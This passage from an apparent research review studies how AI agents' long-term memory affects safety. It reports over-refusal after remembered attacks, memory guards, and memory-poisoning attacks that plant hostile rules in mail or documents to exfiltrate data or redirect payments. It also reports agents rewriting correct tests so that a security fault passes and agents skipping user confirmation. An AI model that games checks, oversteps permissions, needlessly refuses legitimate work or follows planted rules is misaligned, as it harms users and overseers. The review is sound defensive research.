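In another variant, Sun and colleagues replaced Llama-3.1-8B's replies with stock phrases of agreement. The model's safety rate rose to about 90%, but its score on one of the tool-use tests fell from 79% to 50%. They explain that the model picked up a habit of answering in plain text without calling its tools. An agent that calls no tools can do little harm, so the higher safety rate is poor evidence of caution.

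Explanations for why ordinary requests should help are still conjecture. Sun and colleagues suggest that these requests activate an "agent persona", a more careful way of behaving that the system prompt alone does not bring out. They also found that as the history grew, the models' internal states on the same harmful request moved towards a region associated with safe outcomes. Many causes could produce that internal change. A simpler possible explanation is that a request to drain an account stands out more after twenty routine ones.

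### Why the two results differ

Different test cases and models probably explain only part of the difference between the results. Both groups used Agent-SafetyBench and tested Qwen3 models, yet Zhao and colleagues found that four Qwen3 models became 2 to 5 points less safe, while Sun and colleagues found that two others became 5 and 8 points safer. The comparison is imperfect because the groups used different judges and different versions of Qwen3, and only Sun and colleagues ran all 2,000 cases.

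The form of the history is a more promising explanation. Zhao and colleagues gave the agent distilled lessons, while Sun and colleagues left the original conversation in place. The closest test of this difference is *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026). Its agents did harmless work, then started a fresh session with the history as either a raw transcript or a note they had written for themselves.

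In one of their experiments, the agent spent ten sessions repairing outdated software tests, where changing the test was the right thing to do. It then encountered a correct test that failed because the code had a broken safeguard. One such fault gave unknown users administrator rights. The table shows how often each Anthropic model changed the correct test so that it no longer caught the fault.

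| Model | No memory | Raw transcript | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 44.7% | 78.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.2% | 0.8% | 82.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 9.0% | 76.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 41.2% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

The notes did harm in every model, but the transcripts did so only in Sonnet 4.6. Fable 5's figures are hard to compare because its safety classifier cut off 91% of the sessions with transcripts and 39% of those with notes. For the other models, the form of the memory made a very large difference, even though the notes and transcripts came from the same work.

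Liang and colleagues describe what can go wrong in terms of scope. Let $\mathrm{sc}(H)$ be the situations in which a lesson from the history $H$ is justified, and $\mathrm{sc}(m)$ the situations that the wording of the memory $m$ covers. The agent has overgeneralized in writing the note if

$$\mathrm{sc}(m) \setminus \mathrm{sc}(H) \neq \varnothing,$$

that is, if the note covers situations in which the lesson does not hold. "This test was out of date, so I updated it" might become "when a test fails, update the test". A transcript can't fail in this way because it is the history itself, though the agent may still apply it too widely when reading it.

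In another experiment, transcripts did lead to that second kind of error. During minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, the user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation. In a new session, the agent then faced high-stakes tasks from everyday life that called for checking with the user. Sonnet 4.6 went ahead without checking in 0.4% of cases with no memory, 34% with the transcript and 79% with its own note. For Opus 4.8, the rates were 1%, 17% and 16%, so the note was no worse than the transcript. Raw conversation can therefore make an agent less cautious too, at least when it contains permission to skip a check.

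Liang and colleagues rated 93% of the permission notes as broader than the user's instruction. Narrower wording may not solve the problem, though, because the narrower notes led to unsafe actions almost as often as the broadest ones (79% versus 86%).

Harmless history can also make an agent too strict. When users described setbacks caused by feedback that had missed errors, the agents wrote notes about being rigorous. With those notes in memory, Opus 4.7 reported flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

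In the ablation by Sun and colleagues, most of the protection came from the users' ordinary requests, which suggests another reason the form of the memory might matter. Routines and lessons keep the method but leave out most of the requests' wording, so distillation may remove the part that helps. Nobody has tested this by putting the requests back.

No one has varied only the break between sessions either, but Al-Tawaha and colleagues provide indirect evidence from OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw. They filled the agents' memory files with up to 20,000 tokens of routine exchanges with developers, then gave them 20 tasks in which following an earlier workflow note could expose a password or key. Leaks became more common as the files grew, in all seven combinations of model and platform. So storing ordinary exchanges in memory, instead of in the current conversation, did not make these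 agents more careful. This could also be because an exposed key is easy to overlook, whereas the requests in SODA are openly harmful. The numbers are also small. GPT-5.4's highest leak rate on OpenClaw, 10%, is two tasks out of 20.

An experiment could separate these explanations by presenting the same twenty ordinary tasks in three ways, as live conversation, as a transcript in a fresh session, and as distilled lessons, and following each with the same harmful requests.

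### Comparing attacks with an ordinary history

Ordinary work can make an agent more or less cautious, so a test of how attacks change it needs a benign-history control. This control is a second copy of the agent with the same software and memory settings. It goes through the same number of sessions but receives ordinary material wherever the first copy receives an attack. Comparing the second copy with a third that has no history shows the effect of ordinary work alone.

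Suppose, using invented numbers, that the sixth letter succeeds against Dana's assistant 30% of the time with no history, 45% after an ordinary week and 35% after a week with five attacks. A tester who compares only the first and last figures would conclude that the attacks made the assistant slightly more vulnerable. But compared with the ordinary week, the attacks lowered the success rate by ten points. The tester would miss this because routine work alone raised the rate by 15 points.

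If all the attacks arrive in one long session, the tester also has to match the number of ordinary requests that come before each one. Otherwise the agent may face the first attack when it is least cautious and the last after many ordinary requests have made it more cautious, and it would appear to have learned from the attacks.

A tester could adapt Al-Tawaha and colleagues' procedure. They built up an office assistant's memory from a stream of harmless messages and stopped every 200 messages to test a frozen copy with the same 40 requests. The copy was read-only, so testing did not change its memory, and repeating the same requests kept changes in the incoming mail from altering what was tested. They also ran each request without memory. In simulated medical and university offices, memory systems that searched widely through the past reached violation rates of roughly 30% to 50%, mostly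 through errors such as leaking one person's details to another. A system that favored recent messages stayed between about 10% and 20%. Shuffling the messages changed the size of the effect in some systems, but violation rates still trended upward.

To use their scoring for a benign-history control, cases in which memory prevented a violation would have to lower the score. They counted a violation only when the agent with memory misbehaved and the agent without memory did not, so the score could never show an agent becoming safer. They also drew the main test requests from ones that had already caused trouble in a pilot, which makes the violation rates higher than an ordinary office would see.

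None of the experiments on earlier attacks fully controlled for ordinary experience, although some of their results hold without that control. Gadgil and colleagues always put an ordinary session between the two attacks, so ordinary history can't explain why Opus 4.7 ran the unsafe install after a brand promotion but not after a credential theft. Han's comparison of a remembered refusal with a remembered success also holds, because the two records differed only in the outcome. It is less certain how far either record moved the agent from its normal behavior, because Han's baseline was an empty memory rather than a record of unrelated work.

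Le and colleagues' system avoids much of the problem because it discards harmless tasks and stores only successful attacks. An assistant like Dana's would usually keep lessons from both, and far more of them would come from routine, harmless tasks.

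## When does remembering attacks make an agent refuse legitimate work?

An agent is most likely to refuse legitimate work when its memory records that it refused an attack but not how the attack differed from similar legitimate requests. Two memory systems reduce this problem by storing that difference, but neither eliminates it.

### Refusals stored beside ordinary lessons

Besides testing agents with only harmless experience, Zhao and colleagues ran a version closer to real use, in which the agents met 50 harmful tasks among the harmless ones. ReasoningBank stored lessons from both kinds. The researchers set up three versions of the memory. For the harmful tasks, one held only refusals, another held only records of carrying them out, and the third held a mixture. They left the 50 tasks out of the later tests. The web agent ran on GPT-4o, and the household agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-32B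 and Qwen3-14B.

When memory held records of carrying out harmful tasks, the attack success rate kept rising, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-32B it ended higher than with harmless experience alone. When memory held only refusals, all three models tested on household tasks had their lowest attack success rates, but they also completed fewer harmless tasks. Memory that mixed both kinds of record fell between the two on both measures. GPT-4o showed the same pattern on web tasks, where adding refusals kept its attack success rate low, whether or not memory also held records of harmful actions, but reduced its success on harmless tasks.

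Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop in completed tasks to over-refusal. That is plausible, but they measured completed tasks rather than refusals, and an agent can fail a task without refusing it. These agents retrieved only three memory entries at a time, so a stored refusal could displace a lesson that would have helped with the task. Counting refusals on the harmless tasks would distinguish between the two explanations.

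The agents also encountered harmful tasks more often than most office assistants would. If the harmless tasks were the same as in the other ReasoningBank runs, harmful tasks made up about 32% of the web history and 16% of the household history. A memory with fewer refusals might make an agent less likely to refuse legitimate work.

### Refusals earlier in the same session

Sun and colleagues counted refusals within a single conversation. They began with up to 20 harmful requests, each followed by a short refusal, and then gave the model an ordinary task. This shows how models react to refusals in their context, but it does not test persistent memory, where the agent would first have to store the refusals and then retrieve them.

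The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that each model wrongly refused. The last column shows the safety rate on AgentHarm, the set of openly harmful requests, before and after 20 refusals.

| Model | No refusals | 5 refusals | 20 refusals | AgentHarm safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 9.2% | 14.8% | 35% → 94% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | 9.2% | 12.8% | 27% → 92% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 5.9% | 61% → 73% |
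| Qwen3-30B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 63% → 22% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 66% → 82% |
| Gemma 4 4B | 15.7% | 20.4% | 20.8% | 74% → 64% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 74% → 81% |

Safety on AgentHarm improved most for the two Llama models, which also had the largest increases in over-refusal. Gemma 4 4B had the highest final over-refusal rate, but it refused 15.7% of ordinary tasks before it saw any examples, so the examples added only about five percentage points.

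Qwen3-30B refused under 1% of ordinary tasks, but its safety rate on AgentHarm fell by 41 points, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the refusal pattern confusing the model. On SODA, their own benchmark, every model reached a safety rate of 90% to 99% after the same treatment. A low over-refusal rate therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones.

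Average scores on the two tests of ordinary tool use also fell, by 4.3 and 2.4 points, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 20 points on one of them. Sun and colleagues suggest that the examples made models less likely to call tools at all.

These histories contained only harmful requests and refusals. Dana's assistant would also have dozens of honest requests in its history, each followed by completed work, so the experiment may overstate the effect of a few attacks in an ordinary week.

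### Why most refusals can be wrong

Even a small over-refusal rate can matter a great deal when attacks are rare. Suppose that a remembered warning leads an agent to refuse a share $b$ of attacks and a share $f$ of honest requests. If a share $p$ of all requests are attacks, the proportion of its refusals that are correct is

$$\Pr(\text{attack} \mid \text{refusal}) = \frac{b\,p}{b\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

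If $b$ were 90% and $f$ were 5% (invented figures), an agent tested on 500 attacks and 500 honest requests would refuse 450 attacks and 25 honest requests, so about 95% of its refusals would be correct. If only one request in a thousand were an attack, then out of 100,000 requests the agent would refuse 90 of the 100 attacks and 4,995 of the 99,900 honest requests. Only about 2% of its refusals would be correct, even though the warning and the agent's response to it were the same.

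For half of its refusals to be correct at that attack rate, the agent could refuse only about 0.09% of honest requests. Most of the models that Sun and colleagues tested refused far more. After 20 refusals, Llama-3.3-70B refused 12.8% of ordinary tasks. Even if it stopped 99% of attacks, fewer than 1% of its refusals would be correct when one request in a thousand is an attack.

A warning can still be worth having when this figure is low. If a refusal only means that the assistant asks Dana to confirm, the 5% rate means one unnecessary question for every 20 honest requests. She might accept that to prevent a single serious leak. But she might also become so used to the questions that she approves them without reading, and then the warning would no longer protect her. Judging the warning requires some estimate of how much harm each kind of mistake does, as well as the success rates on attacks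 and honest requests.

When attacks are rare, an agent that learns from its own refusals can also become more likely to refuse legitimate requests. If the assistant in the example saved every refusal as an attack, about 98% of those records would be legitimate requests, which could lead to more wrong refusals. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, and none of these experiments tested it.

*SafeCoEvo* (2026) describes agents whose safety memory develops together with a guard, a separate check that can block an agent's actions. Its rules for writing memories address part of this problem. Under these rules, a block is not by itself evidence of over-refusal, nor is it a permanent verdict that the task was unsafe. If later evidence shows that the action was harmless and authorised, the agent should record the conditions that made it acceptable, not a way around the guard. When the evidence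 supports both caution and completing the task, the agent should "prefer a narrowly conditioned lesson that preserves both".

Narrow wording matters because a broad lesson can permit too much or forbid too much. Most of the permission notes that Liang and colleagues studied allowed more than the user had authorized. A blanket rule against sending invoices, written after one justified refusal, would also block legitimate work.

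### Storing an honest lookalike with each attack

*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard whose memory holds both sides of this distinction. The guard, Membrane, is a separate model call that checks a user's request before the agent starts work. It mainly targets jailbreaks, harmful requests reworded to get past a model's safety training.

Membrane's memory consists of records called cells. To build them, the system needs pairs of requests, one harmful and one honest but similar. It learns from each pair in five steps:

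1. The guard judges both requests using its current memory.
2. The system notes whether the harmful request got through, whether the guard refused the honest one, or whether both decisions were correct.
3. A planning model compares the pair with similar cells in memory. It then creates a cell, updates one, deletes one that misled the guard, or changes nothing.
4. If the plan calls for a new or revised cell, a writing model records the method of the attack, the action requested and the harm intended. It also writes the conditions that justify a refusal and those under which a similar request is acceptable.
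5. Ordinary code checks the format and rejects duplicates.

When a new request arrives, the system searches for cells with a similar meaning. A model discards those that don't apply, and the guard reads the rest before deciding. For example, one cell covers requests about weapons that use fiction or research as a pretext. It supports refusing requests for operational detail but allowing brainstorming about safety measures. The search gives more weight to an attack's method than to its topic, so one cell can apply to the same trick on many subjects.

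Choi and colleagues added the system's parts one at a time to see what each contributed. They used Qwen3-8B for both the guard and the model it protected. The table shows averages over six kinds of jailbreak and the original harmful requests, on HarmBench (requests to a chat model) and AgentHarm (tasks for an agent). False refusals are the share of legitimate requests that the system refused.

| Guard's memory | HarmBench: attack success | HarmBench: false refusals | AgentHarm: attack success | AgentHarm: false refusals |
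|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 4.3% | 36.2% | 14.3% |
| Past requests and the guard's verdicts | 42.4% | 1.9% | 30.3% | 12.7% |
| Cells describing attacks only | 15.5% | 13.7% | 18.7% | 27.3% |
| Cells with fields for both sides | 13.7% | 12.2% | 20.8% | 29.3% |
| The same cells, learned from pairs | 13.2% | 3.7% | 22.3% | 13.2% |
| The same, with irrelevant cells discarded | 11.2% | 3.9% | 21.7% | 14.0% |

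Choi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that remembering only attacks can cause over-refusal. Cells that described only attacks greatly reduced attack success compared with no memory, but false refusals rose from 4.3% to 13.7% on HarmBench and from 14.3% to 27.3% on AgentHarm. Adding a field for honest requests made little difference because, they explain, the system had little to put in it without real examples. Once each harmful request was paired with an honest one, false refusals returned to about the level of a guard with no memory, while most of the protection remained.

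The honest HarmBench requests came from the researchers, who might have made them easy for their own system, so they also used two outside tests, XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, whose harmless prompts are designed to resemble harmful ones. On XSTest, the guard wrongly refused 16.0% of the harmless prompts without the memory and 9.1% with it. On OR-Bench-Hard, it wrongly refused 56.9% without the memory and 33.5% with it. The guard still blocked about the same share of openly harmful XSTest prompts, 89.7% compared with 89.5%, so it had not just become more permissive.

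Membrane was not the best guard on every measure. LlamaGuard-3, a model trained specifically to classify unsafe text, refused only 2.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 18.7% of those in OR-Bench-Hard, but it blocked only 82.0% of the harmful prompts.

Results with other models were much worse. When Choi and colleagues repeated the AgentHarm tests on four other open models, the system refused between 11% and 48% of honest tasks, depending on the model and the attack. Without the guard, three of those models refused none, and the fourth refused at most 6%. With Qwen3-32B, the system refused at least 35% of honest tasks for every attack, compared with 7% to 14% in the main tests with the smaller Qwen3-8B. Pairing attacks with honest requests may therefore not prevent false refusals if the model reading the cells applies them too widely.

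In most of these tests, the memory stopped changing before testing began. Choi and colleagues also let it keep learning while the system faced a kind of jailbreak left out of its earlier training. The system answered each request before learning from it. Attack success fell in all 12 tests, but false refusals rose in 11 of them. The largest change was on AgentHarm, against an attack that uses persuasion, where attack success fell from 73.9% to 34.5% and false refusals rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. The starting memory was small and fairly permissive, so reaching an ordinary level of caution may require some increase in false refusals. Even so, a memory designed to limit over-refusal usually became more restrictive as the system faced attacks.

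Learning during use also depended on the researchers pairing every harmful request with a matching legitimate one they had prepared, which a real deployment may not have. A thief who writes to Dana's firm won't include a legitimate letter for comparison, so the system would have to find or invent one. Choi and colleagues leave doing this during use to future work.

False refusals remain a problem when attacks are rare. The last row of the table shows a false refusal rate of 3.9% on HarmBench. At that rate, if one request in a thousand were an attack, only about 2% of refusals would be correct. The legitimate HarmBench requests are not especially suspicious. Three people rated a sample of them 1.23 on average, on a scale from 1 (does not look harmful) to 5 (looks harmful).

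Membrane would also miss the letters to Dana's firm. It screens the task that the user sets, and "deal with this morning's post" is a legitimate task. The hostile text appears only after the assistant opens the mail.

### Learning from the user's corrections

*AGENTANTIBODY* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the outside text an agent reads while it works. It is meant for cases where the user's request doesn't settle what is allowed. For example, if Dana asks her assistant to handle invoice requests, sending an invoice to a stranger would fit her request but not what she wants. The system stores such limits in memory and refines them using her corrections.

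For each passage that could influence the agent, a model describes the requested action, how the passage presents it, and how it relates to the user's task, leaving out names, addresses and other details. The system then compares this description with its stored records, called antibodies. Each antibody contains a description of the same kind, conditions that should be present, exclusions that show the passage is harmless, and a response.

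A record $A$ matches a passage $\alpha$ when the score

$$C(A,\alpha) = \frac{s_i + s_m + s_g}{3}\; G(A,\alpha)$$

reaches the record's threshold. The three $s$ values, each between 0 and 1, measure how closely the passage fits the record's description of the intent, the presentation and the relation to the task. $G$ is zero if any exclusion applies. Otherwise, it is the fraction of the required conditions that are present, or one if the record lists none.

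In an example from Weng and colleagues, a user asks an agent to handle requests for a quarterly financial report, and an outsider emails asking for a copy. The three values are 1.00, 0.75 and 1.00, and both required conditions are present, so the score is about 0.92, above the threshold of 0.75. The agent finds the report but asks the user before sending it. If the user had already authorised sending the report to that person, an exclusion would set the score to zero, however suspicious the email looked. A similar exclusion for people whom Dana has authorised would allow the accountant's request.

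The memory changes mainly when the user labels an action. If the user reports an attack that no record matched, the system creates a new record. If the user reports that the system blocked something legitimate, it adds an exclusion, narrows the description or raises the threshold. If the system blocks an action and the user says nothing, it treats the block as weak evidence, which cannot lower the threshold or make the response stricter. This rule limits how much an agent's own refusals can make it more suspicious, but the system still relies on the user to notice and report mistakes.

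Weng and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo; on AgentDyn, which has longer tasks; and on their own LatentBoundaryBench, where the hostile request fits the user's stated task. In AgentDyn, an agent often has to follow helpful instructions from third parties, so ignoring all outside instructions would make many tasks impossible. Each simulated assistant faced 80 attacks, and the researchers scored every attack before the system could learn from it. They allowed at most ten user labels of each kind per assistant.

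With memory empty at the start, the cumulative attack success rate fell from 35.0% after five attacks to 6.1% after 80, averaged over the three benchmarks. These averages imply that about 4% of the last 75 attacks succeeded. By the end, memory held 2.4 records on average, and about 90% of encounters had matched an existing record.

The attacks were new to the system, but many were probably of a familiar type. In LatentBoundaryBench, for example, every attack breaks one of four rules, such as the rule against paying a new payee without confirmation. Two or three records can cover most of such a series. The results are good evidence that a lesson can carry over to new wording and names, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of attack.

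To see how much the defense hindered legitimate work, Weng and colleagues also measured how often agents completed tasks with no attack present. They compared a memory that started empty with one that started with records written by three volunteers, who had not seen the attacks and used only common security knowledge.

| Agent's model | AgentDojo: no defense | AgentDojo: empty start | AgentDojo: volunteers' records | AgentDyn: no defense | AgentDyn: empty start | AgentDyn: volunteers' records |
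|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.0% | 63.3% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80.0% | 76.7% | 76.7% | 55.6% | 60.0% | 42.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 85.0% | 78.0% | 82.8% | 71.1% | 62.2% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 95.0% | 88.3% | 88.3% | 71.1% | 76.7% | 64.4% |

When agents started with no records, their task completion rate on AgentDojo was 3 to 7 points lower than with no defense. On AgentDyn, two models did slightly better than without the defense. This is probably chance, since the defense has no obvious way to make an attack-free task easier. Starting with the volunteers' records lowered attack success further in most cases, but every model's completion rate on AgentDyn was 7 to 13 points lower than with no defense. General warnings written in advance may fit a particular user's work less well than rules learned from that user's corrections.

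How the agent responds to a match matters as much as what it remembers. AgentAntibody can remove the hostile passage, restrict one action, change the plan or ask the user. In one test with GPT-4o-mini, Weng and colleagues made the agent abandon the whole task after any match. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell only from 3.8% to 2.8%, but the agent finished the user's work in just 13.8% of attacked tasks, down from 57.5%.

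Without an attack, success on AgentDojo stayed about the same, at 65.0% compared with 63.3%. Most of the damage there therefore came from the agent refusing legitimate work that arrived together with an attack, as if Dana's assistant refused to process any of the morning's post because one letter was hostile. A tester who measured over-refusal only on tasks without attacks would miss this.

### Attackers who target the memory

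In their main experiments, Weng and colleagues didn't test AgentAntibody against attackers who study its records to evade them or who try to corrupt them. The system checks each proposed change before saving it. It removes specific names and addresses, tests whether the record still works when the wording changes, and replays the event that prompted the update. The researchers designed these checks with memory poisoning in mind, but their results don't show how well the checks would stop it.

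In one test, Choi and colleagues tried to corrupt Membrane's memory using an attacker who could influence the feedback the system learned from but could not see or edit the memory itself. At a 20% poisoning rate, labelling honest requests as harmful raised false refusals from 10.8% to 15.4%. When the attacker instead labelled harmful requests as honest, attack success rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%.

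A stronger attacker, who could write cells directly into memory, raised the guard's false refusals to 32.1% but still did not push attack success above 2.5%. Giving unverified cells one-tenth of the normal weight in the search brought false refusals back to 10.8%.

These tests did not include an attacker who adapts fully to the defense. The researchers prepared the jailbreaks against the model that Membrane protects and did not let the attacker revise them against the guard and its memory. They also did not test an attacker who knows both the stored cells and the guard's instructions. Such an attacker could write a cell whose description of acceptable requests fits the next attack.

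## How can attackers turn the agent's memory against it?

Attackers can turn the agent's memory against it through memory poisoning. This works only if the agent writes the hostile content to memory, retrieves it in a later session and then acts on it. In Dana's firm, the hostile content might be a note to send a copy of every invoice to an outside address.

If $W$, $R$ and $A$ stand for writing, retrieving and acting, the chance that all three happen is

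$$\Pr(W, R, A) = \Pr(W)\,\Pr(R \mid W)\,\Pr(A \mid W, R).$$

Each rate after the first counts only the cases where the previous step succeeded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant writes the note 90% of the time, retrieves it in half of those cases, and acts on it in 40% of the cases where it retrieves it. The attack then succeeds 18% of the time, and halving any one rate would halve that figure.

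Yang and colleagues planted one hostile instruction at the start of a chain of tasks and tracked it through five memory systems, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. One of the systems, A-MEM, which stores linked notes, kept some form of the instruction in 98.9% of runs. It returned the instruction in 89.8% of all later sessions, including those in the few runs where it had stored nothing. The agent acted on the instruction in 23.4% of the sessions where A-MEM returned it, so the attack changed 21.0% of later tasks (89.8% × 23.4%).

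A thief may need to succeed only once, and with A-MEM the attack succeeded at least once in 45.7% of runs. With Letta, it succeeded at least once in only 16.7% of runs but in 15.3% of later tasks, which suggests that when it worked in a run, it affected nearly every later task in that run.

### Getting hostile text written

An outside attacker usually can't access the agent's memory directly and can only send the agent something to read. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could plant memories this way. They hid instructions in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, using one reusable pattern found by an automated search. In 500 cases they tried to plant a false memory about the user's preferences or beliefs, and in 200 they tried to plant a rule about the agent's later actions. They counted a memory write as successful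 only if the stored entry kept the attacker's meaning.

The table shows results for models that manage their own memory, in set-ups that imitate the commercial assistants where possible. The last two columns cover the action rules in cases where the user's later request was on a related subject. The researchers measured those two hurdles separately from the first so that they would have enough cases to study even if a model seldom wrote false memories.

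| Model | Wrote a false preference or belief | Wrote a rule for later actions | Retrieved the rule | Acted on it, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

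Claude Sonnet 4.6 was protected almost entirely by the fact that it rarely wrote the action rules to memory. When one was in its context, the model followed it 60% of the time. Pulipaka and colleagues report end-to-end rates of 3% to 66% for related agent tasks, depending on the model.

In manual tests on the live web versions of the assistants, ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did in 22. The tests used attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so the results show that the problem exists in real products but don't measure how often a new attack would succeed.

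The software around the model strongly affects how often it stores false memories. GPT-5.5 wrote far fewer of them in a set-up modelled on Claude or Gemini. When a separate program decided what to keep, GPT-5.5's rate of false memories for action rules fell from 91.5% to 46.5%.

Dash and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, in both OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. OpenClaw stored the hostile content in 34% of cases, and the stored content influenced a later session in 17% of those. Hermes stored the hostile content in 67% of cases, and that content influenced a later session in 65% of those. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an overall rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

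Hermes has a looser policy than OpenClaw on what to save, and it condenses its history into memory sooner. The gap in how much they stored was widest for hostile content that looked like an ordinary fact and contained no instruction to remember it. OpenClaw stored 8% of these entries and Hermes stored 65%. Hermes also puts its memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw has to call a search tool first. Saving more and loading it automatically help an agent with long projects, but they also help the attacker. The comparison covers only one model, and in part of the benchmark the researchers gave the agent the hostile text as a labelled block instead of delivering it through a tool.

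Attackers can easily get hostile content into some agents' memory. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) point out that agents with long-term memory tend to retain every interaction. In the researchers' attacks on assistants that read email, about 98% of the hostile messages got into memory, and about 60% of the attacks then took effect.

### Lying dormant until the right request

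A stored instruction has no effect until a request leads the agent to retrieve it. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a program that selects relevant memories returned the false action rules for 94% to 98% of related requests but only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. An attacker therefore benefits from choosing a subject that is sure to come up, such as invoices at Dana's firm.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack built around this kind of waiting. An email assistant reads one hostile message, then goes through up to 100 harmless sessions. When the user later asks about a sensitive subject, such as tax or health, the attack succeeds if the assistant emails all the personal details in that question to the attacker. Software revised each hostile email against a practice copy of the assistant, and the researchers tested the best version on new cases.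 The table shows success rates after 100 harmless sessions. For GPT-5, the researchers reused the emails tuned on GPT-5-mini.

| Type of memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of saved facts, shown in every prompt | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Mem0, which extracts and merges facts | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| Searchable pieces of past conversations | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Recent history kept in the context | 100% | 60% | 35% |

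Gemini's rates were high right after the attack and did not steadily decline over the 100 sessions, but they depended on chance details such as the order of the harmless sessions. When the researchers shuffled those sessions for the version that keeps recent history, the attack worked every time in 14 of 20 trials and much less often in the other six.

In other experiments, planted text had little lasting effect. Yang and colleagues filled memory with about 48 ordinary conversations before the attack. A-MEM then returned the planted text in only 38% of later sessions, and the attack changed 4.7% of later tasks. With Letta, the attack changed no later tasks.

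These results can be reconciled because the tests differed in two ways. Yang and colleagues counted every later task, including many on other subjects, while Das and colleagues counted only the session in which the user raised the subject the attacker was waiting for. Das and colleagues also ran their harmless sessions after the attack, whereas in Yang and colleagues' test, ordinary conversations were already competing for space in memory when the hostile text arrived. A low average across all tasks can hide a high success rate on the task the attacker is targeting. Even in the crowded memories, the attack on a system called Memora changed just 5.3% of later tasks but succeeded at least once in 45.2% of runs.

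Planted text can also spread to other memory entries, because when the agent acts on a planted instruction, the record of that session may be saved to memory. In about 40% of the sessions where A-MEM returned hostile text, at least some of it came from entries that the system had created or rewritten after the attack. Deleting the original entry would not have removed those.

### Storing a rule without acting on it

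*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) shows that an agent that stores a hostile rule can be unsafe even if it never follows the rule. In the first of four sessions, the agent looked up company rules and saved the ones it found. One document was a fake company policy that required the agent to copy outgoing mail to an outside address. After two unrelated sessions, the user asked in the fourth for a draft of a project update.

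Leong tested 29 versions of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 18 of them sent mail to the attacker in at least some runs. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the attacker's address in memory in most or all of their 40 runs but never sent anything to it.

But these three models had sent almost no email to anyone, because the user had asked only for a draft and supplied no content. When Leong provided the content and asked for the email to be sent, GPT-5.4 copied in the attacker in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 5 and Haiku 4.5 in 6. Because the follow-up changed both the content and the request, it can't show which made the difference. It does show that the earlier zeros didn't come from resisting the attack. A tester who asked Dana's assistant only for drafts could also mistake a lack of sent email for resistance.

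When an agent follows a planted rule, the user may see nothing wrong. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran 288 cases three times on OpenClaw and Claude Code, using both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with each agent. In one case, an imported file changes where an expense payment should go. The researchers then remove the file and ask for an ordinary expense summary in a new session. The table covers the cases in which the hostile rule came from outside content.

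| Agent and model | Kept the rule | Followed it, if kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 83% | 75% | 63% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 76% | 57% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 92% | 63% | 57% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 59% | 49% |

In 56% of the cases where the agent had kept the rule, it made the attacker's choice, finished the user's task and showed no odd behavior. Dana would have received a complete, well-formatted summary with the wrong account number.

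### Why coding agents looked harder to poison

Gadgil and colleagues had trouble getting coding agents to overwrite their own memory with outside text, so they planted their hostile rules by hand. That is hard to reconcile with the 92% write rate another team measured for Claude Code. The two teams ran Claude Code on different models, but several other differences between the studies probably matter more.

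How easily an attacker can plant a memory depends partly on the kind of memory the agent uses. An instruction file governs every later session, but the agent has to decide to edit it. Systems such as Mem0 and A-MEM routinely save material from each session, so an attacker doesn't have to persuade the agent to edit a file.

The tasks also differ. Wang and colleagues asked the agent to adopt a working convention in the first session, and prompted it once more if it hadn't saved the rule. Leong asked the agent to save any company rules it found. Both requests make sense in an office, but they encourage the agent to save what the attacker wants saved. A coding agent fixing a function has much less reason to save a rule from a web page.

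An attack's success rate also depends on the attacker's effort. Pulipaka and colleagues compared their own attack, which an automated search had produced, with a simpler one from earlier research. Theirs planted false preferences in GPT-5.4 99% of the time and in Claude Sonnet 4.6 64% of the time, while the simpler attack succeeded 3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and never on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A few failed attempts by hand are therefore weak evidence that a memory is safe. No one has varied the memory type, the task and the attacker's effort one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each affects the success rate.

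### Warnings and hostile rules in the same store

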